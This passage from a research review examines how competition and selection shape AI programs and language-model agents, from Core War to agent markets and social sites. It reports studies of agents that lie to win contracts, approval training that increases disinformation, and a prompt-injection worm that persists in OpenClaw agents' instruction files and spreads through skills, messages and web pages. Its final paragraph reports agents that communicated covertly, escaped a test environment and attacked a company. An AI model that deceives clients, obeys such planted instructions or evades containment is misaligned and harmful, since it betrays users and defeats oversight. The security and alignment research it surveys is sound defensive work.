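History made less difference to whether champions improved at all. They became more general even when each round used only the last champion as an opponent. The simple cycle of three strategies would not predict this. One possible reason is that every round began its search with all the earlier champions in the archive, so their code could still be modified even when they no longer took part in the battles.

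### Similar behaviour from different code

The 96 runs had no contact with each other, but their champions gradually became more alike in behaviour. Kumar and colleagues described each champion by its scores against the human-written warriors, and the variation in these scores between runs fell over the rounds. They also converted each champion's source code into a list of numbers with a text-embedding model, which places similar texts close together, and found that the variation in code did not fall. The embeddings contained some information about function, because a simple statistical model could use them to predict 44 per cent of the variation in how general the warriors were.

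Kumar and colleagues compare the result to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species evolve similar traits such as eyes. The rules of Core War plausibly explain it. On average, the best warriors started many processes and used little memory. An opponent has to stop every process to win, so running many is an advantage whichever warrior a run starts from.

However, the convergence was weak. It appeared only in averages across many runs, and the fitted trend implies that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The runs also used the same language model and instructions, which may have contributed to the convergence. Some convergence could also result from improvement alone, because two warriors that each beat 90 per cent of opponents must have the same result against at least 80 per cent of them, while two that each beat half may have no results in common.

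Champions also changed less from round to round as each run went on, partly because of the method. Each new champion joins the list of opponents and alters the task less than the one before, since the second opponent makes up half of the opposition when it is added and the tenth makes up only a tenth.

Populations can also converge because agents copy each other. In *CATArena* (2025), coding agents play repeated tournaments and can see each other's programs, and the weaker agents imitate successful strategies. Kumar and colleagues' result is more surprising because champions from separate runs could not learn from each other.

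### What the Core War experiment imposes

The scoring rule makes cooperation pointless. As long as at least one warrior is alive, the total number of points does not depend on what the warriors do, so a warrior can gain only at the others' expense. Warriors also have nothing to trade and cannot leave for a better partner.

Evolution also happens outside the game. A warrior that fills the memory with copies of itself may win the battle, but those copies do not enter the next round. Instead, the search algorithm selects which code to keep by its score, as a breeder would. The programs also exploited the simulator itself in at least one way, with code that made numbers grow astronomically large, and the team had to modify the simulator to handle it.

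The experimenters also chose to keep a list of past champions and bring them back for every battle, whereas Avida's parasites kept old functions in their own genomes. The past champions cannot respond to a newcomer, so only one side adapts in any round. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that in settings such as cybersecurity, large populations adapt at the same time. The 77 per cent fall in cycling therefore shows the effect of a deliberately kept record. Competitors that face only their current rivals would not get this benefit unless old strategies survived among those rivals.

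### Competitors that learn during the contest

In *Petri Dish NCA* (2025), Zhang, Risi and Darlow had neural networks learn while competing for territory. In a neural cellular automaton (NCA), a small neural network repeatedly updates each cell of a grid based on the cells around it. Zhang and colleagues put up to 15 such networks on one grid of 256 by 256 cells.

Each network proposes a change to the cells it occupies and their neighbours. Part of the proposal is an attack and part is a defence, each a list of numbers. A network's strength in a cell depends on how closely its attack matches its opponents' defences. The system converts these strengths into shares of control. Networks can share a cell, but one with too small a share loses it. If we ignore the background environment, which also competes, strengths of 1 and 0 give shares of 73 and 27 per cent. With the minimum share at 40 per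 cent, the weaker network loses the cell. Strengths of 0.3 and 0 give 57 and 43 per cent, so both networks stay.

The networks adjust their own connections by gradient descent throughout the run to increase their territory, so they change by learning rather than selection. Zhang and colleagues saw territories that grew and shrank in turn, wave-like patterns, and pairs of networks whose territories expanded and contracted together. They interpret the pairs as a sign of cooperation, but call the results preliminary and did not test whether either partner benefited.

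These outcomes depend heavily on the settings. Berdica, Foerster and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolving Many Worlds* that such worlds often freeze, turn into noise or end with one network in control. Their run with the original settings produced noise. They obtained lasting variety by running 30 worlds in parallel and regularly replacing the least novel ones with altered copies of the most novel. In runs with seven networks per world, several networks coexisted throughout. But the selection rule favoured worlds that looked and behaved differently from the rest, so this coexistence does not show what competition alone would produce.

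Darlow (2026), in *Digital Ecosystems*, found that changing only the learning method could change the course of the contest. In runs that started from the same saved state with five networks, plain gradient descent led to stable territories. Adding momentum, which makes each adjustment continue partly in the direction of earlier ones, led the networks to take turns at dominance. Darlow's explanation is that a network with momentum keeps adapting to the previous leader after a new one has taken over, which gives a third network a chance to lead. Adam, a widely used method that adjusts its step size automatically, produced waves at a low learning rate and sudden bursts at a high one, when a single network briefly held about 75 per cent of the grid.

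If that explanation is right, cycling can come from how competitors learn as well as from strategies that beat each other in a circle. Darlow presents these as exploratory observations that need repeating with different random starts. The networks' survival is not good evidence of stable coexistence, because the training objective favoured the weakest networks and the system planted five new cells for any network that had almost died out.

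## Language-model agents under selection in games and markets

In the Core War experiment, a language model rewrote the competing programs but took no part in the battles. In the experiments below, the competitors are language-model agents, and what one agent passes to another is usually text, such as instructions or advice. Selection is harder to identify here because a language model that rewrites instructions may change them in the same direction every time, whereas Tierra and Avida mutated their programs at random.

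### A market for arithmetic

The best-controlled case is *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, in which Charlie Pilgrim and colleagues ran populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds. In each round, every agent received the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936), and submitted an answer. All the agents were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking switched off. They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each task.

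Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy condition, the market fined an agent 500 units for a wrong answer. In the token condition, errors cost nothing, but the market charged 1 unit for every output token (a word fragment). An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left. The system then picked one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote that agent's prompt "with variation" to create the replacement.

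An agent that is right with probability $p$ gains an average of $100-500(1-p)$ per round in the accuracy market. To break even, it has to be right 80 per cent of the time in that market, or keep its output to 100 tokens in the token market. The first agents lost an average of about 215 units a round in the accuracy market and 209 in the token market, which would bankrupt an agent in about five rounds.

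The team ran each condition ten times, along with a neutral condition that had no payments:

| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Output tokens, round 1 | Output tokens, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Output charged for | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

By the last round, the average agent in the accuracy market was earning about 70 units a round. The average agent in the token market was still losing 60, so about two agents there continued to go bankrupt each round.

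The agents could not have worked out what the market rewarded, because their prompts did not mention the payment rule or the possibility of bankruptcy, they received no feedback on their answers, and they kept no memory between rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts was not told the rule either. Even so, late prompts in the token market included instructions such as "You are a silent calculator", while those in the accuracy market included instructions to double-check calculations.

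### What changed without selection

In the neutral condition, the system removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. Accuracy still rose by 29 percentage points, half as much as in the accuracy market. With only ten runs, the rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.117). But Pilgrim and colleagues could not rule out that rewriting alone pushes prompts toward longer and more careful answers.

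The effect of selection is therefore best measured by comparing each population with the neutral populations in the final round, rather than with its own starting point. Accuracy was 67 per cent in the neutral populations, 94 per cent where errors were fined, and 10 per cent where output was charged for, so fining errors raised accuracy by 27 points and charging for output lowered it by 57. Both differences were significant. Measured from the starting point, the changes would have been a gain of 57 points and a loss of 27. Output was also significantly shorter in the token market than in the neutral condition. Answers were longer in the accuracy market, at 443 tokens compared with 383, but this could have been due to chance or to the rewriting.

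If anything, the comparison understates the accuracy market's effect. Agents in that market went bankrupt less often as they improved, so an average run used only 39 different prompts, compared with 68 in a neutral run. If rewriting prompts raises accuracy by itself, it had more opportunities to do so in the neutral runs.

### Why cheap answers were wrong answers

Accuracy collapsed even though the token market did not penalise correct answers, because it penalised longer output and the agents that wrote more tended to be more accurate. Models generally do better at long multiplication when they write out the steps. The correlation between accuracy and output length was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. It was 0.78 in the neutral condition alone, so selection did not create it.

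Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits. Selection on one also changes the other, so the side effects of an incentive are hard to predict when nobody knows which traits are linked. Pilgrim and colleagues chose a link that was already well known.

They suggest testing a market that prices both traits, and their averages allow a rough estimate of the result. If the market charged for tokens and also fined each error $F$, an agent like those at the end of the accuracy market would net $100-443-0.06F$ per round, and one like those at the end of the token market would net $100-160-0.90F$. The accurate agent would do better if $F$ were above about 337, and the terse one would do better if it were lower. At a fine of 500, the accurate agent would lose 373 units a round and the terse one 510, so both would still go bankrupt, but the terse one sooner.

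The prompts' family trees also show how strong selection was. Each run began with 20 founding prompts. By the end, an average of 6.7 founders still had descendants in the neutral condition, compared with 5.1 in the accuracy market and 1.3 in the token market. The whole population descended from a single founder in eight of the ten token runs and in none of the neutral ones. Agents were replaced at about the same rate in both conditions, so turnover alone can't explain the difference. Even in the neutral condition, chance eliminated about two-thirds of the lineages in 25 rounds.

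### Selection without exploitation

Agents with terse prompts replaced agents with wordy ones without taking anything from them. The agents did not trade, communicate or see each other's answers, and no agent's pay depended on what the other 19 did. They competed only to be copied when a place became free. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function.

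If anyone lost out, it was whoever wanted the answers, because nine in ten were wrong. The closest parallel in Tierra is the program that requested twice the memory it needed and so received more processor time. The agents and this program both gained from how rewards were allocated, not by taking from a neighbour. No agent knew there was a reward, although the result looks like reward gaming.

The experiment shows that a market can change the behaviour of a population of language-model agents even if no individual agent changes. It can't show whether such agents would evolve into parasites or cheaters, because the rules gave them no access to one another. It also used only one model and one kind of task, and the team adjusted some settings in a pilot.

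### Generosity passed on as advice

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studies populations of language models using the donor game, in which agents can exploit each other. Twelve agents each start with 10 units. In every round, they form pairs of one donor and one recipient. The donor can give up any amount, and the recipient gets twice that amount. Agents alternate between the two roles for 12 rounds and never meet the same partner twice.

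If nobody gives anything, everyone ends with 10 units. If every donor gives everything, each first-round recipient has 30 units, then gives them all to an agent with nothing, who receives 60. The amount keeps doubling until half the agents have 61,440 each and the other half have none, an average of 30,720. But giving always leaves the donor with fewer units right away, so agents have a reason to cheat.

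Since partners never meet again, a recipient can't repay its donor. Cooperation has to rest on indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those who have helped others. To make this possible, the game let a donor see what share of its resources the recipient gave away in the previous round, what that recipient's partner had given in the round before that, and so on for up to three rounds.

After each game, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents received the survivors' strategies and scores as advice and modified that advice to write their own strategies. The process lasted ten generations. Unlike the arithmetic agents, these agents knew the rules, including that the best-performing half would survive, so they could plan for selection.

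Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models from 2024. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average resources rose over the generations, but only three of the five runs became cooperative. In those three, the first generation gave away 50 to 54 per cent of its resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. This suggests a threshold for initial giving, although five runs are too few to establish one. Resources declined slightly in all five GPT-4o runs. Several runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash improved for a while before cooperation crashed.

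The agents' strategies also changed. One Claude agent in the first generation opened by donating 40 per cent, while one in the tenth opened with 62 per cent and had a detailed formula for cutting donations to ungenerous partners. The corresponding GPT-4o agents opened with 20 per cent in the first generation and 6 per cent in the tenth. When donors could see only one round of history, cooperation was weaker among Claude agents and did not emerge among Gemini agents.

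In another version, a donor could spend some of its resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude populations became richer on average when they had this option, although they used it in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. Gemini populations used it in 14 per cent of encounters and became much poorer.

### The missing control

At least three things could have made the Claude populations more generous. They might have started out generous, new agents might have written strategies more generous than the advice they received, or generous agents might have been more likely to survive, which is the only one of the three that is selection for cooperation.

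There is some evidence of selection, which favoured the more generous agents in six generations of Claude's best run and two of GPT-4o's. But new Claude agents were also frequently more generous than the survivors who advised them, and new GPT-4o agents were less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they cannot rule out such a bias without comparing new agents' strategies against a fixed background population.

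The experimenters could also test for it with a neutral condition, choosing the six survivors at random and leaving everything else unchanged. If Claude's donations still rose, the cause would be how the model rewrites advice rather than which agents prospered. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) likewise removes selection to isolate the bias a language model introduces when it repeatedly rewrites computer programs.

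### Newer models in repeated games

Later studies use newer models and other games. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in plain language and then converted them into code. A population of 12 players, each with one of these three attitudes, then evolved by a Moran process, in which players with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce and each copy replaces another player. The process continues until only one attitude remains.

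This design has a built-in neutral benchmark. If payoffs made no difference, an attitude's chance of taking over would equal its initial share. The table gives the percentage of 500 runs in which aggressive players took over, using strategies that the models wrote in response to a direct request:

| Model | Equal start (33% expected by chance) | Aggressive majority (67% expected) | Aggressive majority, with 10% of moves flipped (67% expected) |
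|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 22% | 52% |

Selection strongly disfavored aggressive strategies when players made no mistakes. Claude's aggressive strategies earned 1.0 point per round against each other and 1.9 against cooperative ones, while cooperative strategies earned nearly 3 against each other. Like extortioners, aggressive strategies were seriously handicapped by their poor scores against each other. Mistakes removed most of this disadvantage, probably because they disrupted cooperation between cooperative players.

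In the most alarming result, aggressive strategies from Gemini 2.5 Flash took over in 77 per cent of runs, under one set of prompts and with moves subject to error. But these strategies started with two-thirds of the population, so selection added only about 10 percentage points to the benchmark rate.

How well a model writes aggressive strategies also affects how often they take over. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its own strategies, the aggressive ones took over in 23 per cent of runs from an equal start, up from 2 per cent. With an aggressive majority and no mistakes, the figure rose from 12 to 59 per cent. The experimenter requested equal numbers of each kind of strategy, so these increases came from the model writing aggressive strategies better, not from choosing them more often.

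Cooperation is harder to protect in large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis and colleagues had users copy the model and attitude of better-paid peers, and found that selfish attitudes came to dominate in larger groups. In one of their games, contributing becomes less rewarding as the group grows. Each player can keep one unit or contribute it to a pool, which is doubled and divided equally among all players. A contributor gets back half of its unit in a group of 4, but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64. Everyone would earn 2 if all contributed and 1 if nobody did. Players see only how many others contributed in the last round, so unlike a player in a two-person game, they cannot single out a cheater.

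*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) examines public gossip as a possible remedy for cheating among strangers. It adds gossip to a donation game in which no pair meets more than once and analyses when this gives self-interested agents a reason to donate.

### Habits that models bring with them

Models differ widely in how much they cooperate, even without selection among them. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The rate fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent across four generations of OpenAI models but rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent in Google's models.

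Such differences make it risky to attribute a population's final level of cooperation to evolution. They also mean that results from one generation of models may not apply to the next. GPT-4o did worst in the donor game, but in Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models. The two experiments differ in the game, the selection process and the model, and any of these could explain the reversal.

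Models also adjust to their partners without any selection. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 had similar overall cooperation rates, between 52 and 57 per cent. Across the three models, the rate was 91 per cent with generous partners and 18 per cent with extortionate ones. The models therefore mostly did not give in to extortion, unlike the learner in Press and Dyson's theory.

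### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

In the experiments with populations, agents that did badly disappeared. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying and colleagues instead let each agent revise its own instructions after finding out whether it had won a contract. They call this self-evolution, but it is a form of learning.

Two agents bid for each job, and neither fits it perfectly. In one example, a client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, while a senior developer needs 10 days but charges $6,500. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say. A second copy of GPT-4o compares their statements with their true profiles and counts the falsehoods. Two human experts checked 50 sessions and largely agreed with the judgments of both copies.

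The team tested six models on 50 such jobs. The following results come from the version in which the prompt did not mention deception:

| Model | Sessions with a falsehood, before | After | Turns with a falsehood, before | After | Contracts won, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% | 64% | 78% | 6% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 96% | 54% | 70% | 4% | 36% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 90% | 36% | 48% | 10% | 40% |
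| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 88% | 94% | 52% | 68% | 8% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 | 88% | 92% | 44% | 56% | 2% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 84% | 92% | 40% | 60% | 4% | 20% |

Deception was already common before revision. Revision increased the proportion of turns containing a falsehood by 12 to 20 percentage points, but the proportion of sessions with at least one falsehood rose by only 4 to 8 percentage points. The prompts encouraged agents to persuade the client, and the client could not check their claims.

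The large rise in contracts won is hard to interpret. Before revision, the two bidders' recorded win rates add up to 12 per cent or less for every model, although the client had instructions to name one of the two as the winner. It is unclear what happened in the remaining sessions, so the rise may not simply reflect more persuasive lies.

Ying and colleagues also compared agents that revised freely with agents that they steered toward honesty or deception. They tested three models on ten jobs, using only prompts that explicitly allowed deception. Gemini won every contract under honesty guidance. However, about 40 per cent of turns under that guidance still contained falsehoods, and the number of false claims per session rose above 5 for two of the models, compared with about 3.7 after free revision. They interpret this count as a sign of more intense rhetoric, but they define it as the number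 of deceptive claims.

Deceptive instructions also transferred better to new jobs than honest ones. After deception-guided revision on one job, Gemini and Qwen won all the contracts in nine others, while Qwen won 67 per cent after honesty-guided revision. This is the paper's best evidence that revision can produce a general habit of deceiving, but the sample was small.

The paper describes deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that resists invasion by rare alternatives once most of a population uses it. The experiment did not test this, because each agent revised its instructions only once and successful instructions did not spread to other agents. There was also no control group of agents that revised their instructions without learning the result, so it is unclear how much of the change came from losing contracts and how much from being asked to write a better strategy.

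### Training for an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. Each model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or news story, and GPT-4o mini chose between them while playing 20 different characters. They then trained the model on the message that most characters preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the characters' comments. The prompts told the models to stay faithful to the source material.

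The results below are for the version with comments. A 50 per cent win rate would mean audiences liked the trained and untrained models equally.

| Model and task | Win rate against untrained model | Harmful behaviour measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
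| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 17 of 1,024 posts before training to about 49 after. The test for disinformation checked for numbers that were not in the source, such as a death toll of 80 where the article reported at least 78.

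Harmful behaviour increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts. The increases did not always come with greater success. With the simpler training, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent, but the pitches were almost exactly as popular as before, at 50.1 per cent.

The results also depended on how the audience was described. When El and Zou described its members by age, income and other demographic traits instead of short biographies, populist language and misrepresentation still increased on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

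People also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them 520 times out of 925. The test treated these choices as independent, but they came from only 38 participants, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.00016 implies. The test also did not measure whether people preferred the false pitches in particular.

### What varied, what passed on and who selected

Although these studies often use the language of evolution or competition, they changed different things:

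| Study | What varied | What passed on | Who or what selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* | System prompts | A rewritten prompt | Bankruptcy and profit |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Donation strategies | Survivors' strategies, as advice | Resources at the end of the game |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | Three attitudes | An exact copy of the attitude | Payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma |
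| *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* | Models and attitudes | The choice of model and attitude | Users copying better-paid peers |
| *Evolving Deception* | One agent's instructions | Revised instructions, kept by the same agent | The agent itself, after learning the result |
| El and Zou | Messages from one model | Changes to that model's weights | A simulated audience |

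In the first four, a population changes because some variants spread at the expense of others, while in the last two, a single agent or model changes. El and Zou's procedure selects among messages, but the messages serve as training data for one model and do not compete to leave descendants.

Exploitation is possible in all of these settings except the arithmetic market. A cheater in the donor game gains from other agents' generosity, and a deceptive bidder or seller gains from the trust of a client or audience. In the bidding and approval experiments, whoever chose the winner could not check the claims, so lying carried no direct penalty. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and might penalise fabrications, which would reduce the effect.

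The bidding and approval studies also lack a counterpart to the neutral condition. Ying and colleagues could have given agents randomly chosen results, so that the agents revised their instructions without useful information about what wins. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones but could also have trained a model on messages picked at random from each pair. If falsehoods had increased in that model too, the cause would have been training on its own output rather than the audience's approval.

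## Exploitation among deployed agents: worms, false skills and shared exploits

In most of those experiments, one agent could affect another only through the moves of a game. Agents that use tools to work for real users have many more ways to affect each other. They read messages from strangers, install software that others recommend, and keep notes that shape what they do the next day. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running such agents, had more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. An OpenClaw agent loads its standing instructions from text files whenever it starts. By default it can also edit those files, run commands and post in group chats.

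A program in Tierra could run a neighbour's code. An OpenClaw agent can similarly follow instructions in another agent's messages, because its owner's instructions and a stranger's messages reach the language model in the same form.

### Instructions that copy themselves

A text can spread among agents if it contains instructions to pass it on. Morris II, a worm that researchers built in 2024, spread this way among AI email assistants. According to *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the assistants retrieved stored emails containing the worm and reproduced it in their replies. The worm never changed an assistant's own instructions, so it stopped spreading once the assistant no longer retrieved the email. The tests used simplified assistants in a small sandbox.

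AgentWorm lasts longer because the receiving agent writes the worm's text into its own standing instructions. The agent then follows that text after every restart and passes it on to agents it meets later. Zhang and colleagues tested the worm on an isolated network of unmodified OpenClaw agents. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent saved the text, carried out a harmful task after restarting, and passed the text on.

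The worm travelled by one of three channels: a web page, a direct message, or a skill, which is a package of instructions and code that gives an agent a new ability. The team combined each channel with three harmful tasks and five language models, and ran every combination 50 times, for 2,250 trials. An infected agent could make up to three attempts on its target. The table gives the percentage of trials that succeeded:

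| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66 | 91 | 96 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73 | 89 | 71 | 78 |
| GLM-5 | 39 | 90 | 39 | 56 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42 | 87 | 39 | 56 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37 | 53 | 31 | 40 |
| All five | 51 | 82 | 55 | 63 |

Skills worked best overall, probably because an agent that installs one expects to follow its set-up instructions. Repeated attempts also helped, with DeepSeek's rate rising from 54 per cent after one attempt to 78 per cent after up to three. No agent removed the worm by itself, and in all 90 further trials the text was still in place after five restarts.

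The worm spread further through channels that copied it more accurately. A web page or skill file stays the same however many agents use it, but a language model paraphrases a direct message before passing it on. After a few agents, an order from a coordinator had become a suggestion from a peer. The worm passed from one agent to the next 96 per cent of the time by skill, 86 per cent by web page and 74 per cent by message. If those rates held at every step, 82 per cent of skill chains would get through five agents, compared with 47 per cent of web-page chains and 22 per cent of message chains.

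The spread through all 40,000 OpenClaw agents is only a projection. Zhang and colleagues assumed that, per cycle, every infected agent meets five others and owners clean up 5 per cent of infections. The share of infected agents then settles at 95 to 97 per cent, depending on the model. If owners clean up half of all infections per cycle, it settles at 37 to 58 per cent. If each agent also meets only one other per cycle, the worm dies out. They expect slower spread in practice, since real channels are busier, some owners change the default settings, and people may notice the odd requests.

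The researchers wrote the worm, so this exploitation comes from human design, helped by the models' trained habit of following plausible instructions. Selection contributed little. Paraphrasing creates variants, and some stop spreading, but the researchers report none that spread better than the original.

### Why carriers can look healthy

Zhang and colleagues tested several defences on four of the models. Without them, the worm had succeeded 65 per cent of the time on these models. Telling agents in their instructions to be careful lowered the rate to 55 per cent. Other warnings combined with an explicit rule against changing their own configuration at others' request lowered it to 37 per cent. Such warnings are weak because the worm ends up in the same trusted files as the warning, and the model often follows whichever is more specific.

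Restricting which commands an agent could run stopped all the harmful tasks, but agents still saved the worm in 75 per cent of trials and passed it on in 70 per cent, close to the rates without the restriction. The team calls such agents "asymptomatic carriers". An owner who looked only for damage would wrongly conclude that the defence had stopped the worm.

The only built-in control that stopped the spread was a sandbox that discards an agent's file changes when a session ends. This removes the worm's heredity, so it works even if the agent is still just as likely to follow the worm's instructions. Yet none of the 82 public configuration files that the team could analyse had the sandbox switched on, and only three restricted commands. These files may not represent all users, but inconvenience is a plausible reason for the pattern. One owner complained that approving commands took 20 to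 30 minutes a day, and loosened the control. Koonin and colleagues expected replicators to lose burdensome defences while parasites are rare, and owners who have never encountered a worm have a similar incentive to weaken theirs.

Hermes, an independently written framework, has similar weaknesses to OpenClaw. An adapted version of the worm succeeded in 57 per cent of trials on Hermes, compared with 91 per cent for the skill channel on OpenClaw with the same model. Hermes also lets agents revise their own memory and tools as they work. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports planting 40 harmful items through that process, all of which persisted.

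### Skills that imitate trusted ones

Skills have already spread real attacks. People share them through online registries, and an installed skill usually has the same access to the computer as the user. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 98,380 skills collected from two registries in January 2026. A scan of their text and code flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The team ran these in isolated containers stocked with fake passwords, and two researchers reviewed the 762 that behaved oddly. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 per cent of all the skills collected.

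The true number is higher, because each test run lasted at most a minute. The researchers rechecked a tenth of the suspicious skills that had passed and found that 1.9 per cent were attacks, which suggests they missed about 80 in all.

A single actor produced 54.1 per cent of the confirmed malicious skills, using a template to imitate well-known brands. Most of the harmful content was in the written instructions, and only 8.5 per cent of the vulnerabilities were in executable code. The attackers therefore exploited agents' tendency to follow written instructions as well as users' trust in familiar brands.

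Other counts of malicious skills differ widely. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 among 150,108 skills in seven registries, or 0.27 per cent. But Cisco, as cited in *SKILLLITE* (2026), said in March 2026 that one campaign, ClawHavoc, had planted more than 800 skills in ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, about a fifth of all the skills there. The counts cover different registries at different times, and the academic teams confirmed each case individually. A few campaigns can also dominate a single marketplace. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found that the 703 malicious skills it analysed from ClawHub reflected a few large campaigns.

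*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that ClawHavoc gave its skills names very similar to those of popular skills. Automated accounts also downloaded malicious skills in bulk and posted favourable reviews, and one such skill reached the top of its category before anyone discovered it. These skills mimic an invitation instead of a warning, so the mimicry threshold works in reverse. If a theft does 500 times as much harm as a genuine skill does good, installing on trust does more harm than good on average once about 0.2 per cent of such skills are false.

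The registries removed all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported, but removal does not delete copies that people have already installed. One skill in *MalSkillBench* made every later session of the agent run the attacker's code, even if the user never invoked the skill again. *Technical Report* (2026), which reviewed 76 malicious cases, found that attackers also republish the same skill under new names and authors. Scanning helps but misses many malicious skills. Of the skills that *MalSkills* confirmed, 262 were in three registries that already advertised security checks.

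Human attackers designed and uploaded these skills. Downloads and ratings influence which skills users install, so they could act as a form of selection, but attackers faked both. None of these studies traces whether skills that escape detection become templates for later ones, which would be evidence of selection.

### Moltbook and its human authors

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, accounts there appeared to have founded a religion, declared hostility to humanity and begun inventing a private language. It is unclear whether this behaviour spread through agents reading one another, because humans could post through agents' accounts, and security researchers found that the site's claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people.

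In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to distinguish agents from people. OpenClaw agents typically wake at fixed intervals of four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, give well above 1.

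Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy. Another 54.8 per cent scored above 1, which suggests human prompting, and the rest were unclear. Li then traced six viral episodes to their origins. None began with a clearly autonomous account. Four began with irregular accounts, one resulted from the site's design, and one had mixed origins.

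A 44-hour shutdown forced owners to reconnect their agents by hand, and 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li treats this as confirmation of the timing method, but it shows only that attentive owners ran those accounts, not who wrote their posts. Timing was also unrelated to promotional language and other signs of human involvement in the text. The evidence is good enough to reject the viral episodes as examples of spontaneous agent culture, but much weaker for classifying any particular account.

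Ideas did not spread far between agents. About 94 per cent of comments replied directly to a post, not to another comment. In the few longer exchanges, the original post's characteristics faded with a half-life of 0.58 replies if a human had probably started the thread and 0.72 if an agent had. At those rates, only 30 to 38 per cent of them would remain after one reply.

Attempts at exploitation were common. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) labelled 1.48 per cent of 228,684 posts as malicious, including posts that urged agents to hand over passwords or install untrusted skills. It labelled about another 16.6 per cent as toxic or manipulative, but warns that its test for manipulation may flag too many posts. These figures measure how often agents encountered such posts and don't show how often they obeyed them. Two spam campaigns also flooded the site, at one point with about 5,000 posts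 in a minute. Li describes a separate case in which four accounts produced 32 per cent of all comments until the site intervened and their share fell to 0.5 per cent.

Some behaviour did come from the agents. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 of them for a month and found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes and drifted away from their stated personalities. *Form Without Function* (2026) used changes to the site's instructions to test which behaviours depended on them. Posting volume and spam changed with the instructions, but the agents' uniform vocabulary and flattering tone did not, so those probably came from the models' training. It also found that votes carried little information about quality. Moltbook therefore provides examples of human attackers and trained habits, but no good evidence that selection among agents produced the scams or the manifestos.

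### A message board that agents built

The clearest case of agents sharing exploits occurred inside OpenAI. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how, without human direction, agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, broke out of their test environment in July 2026, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

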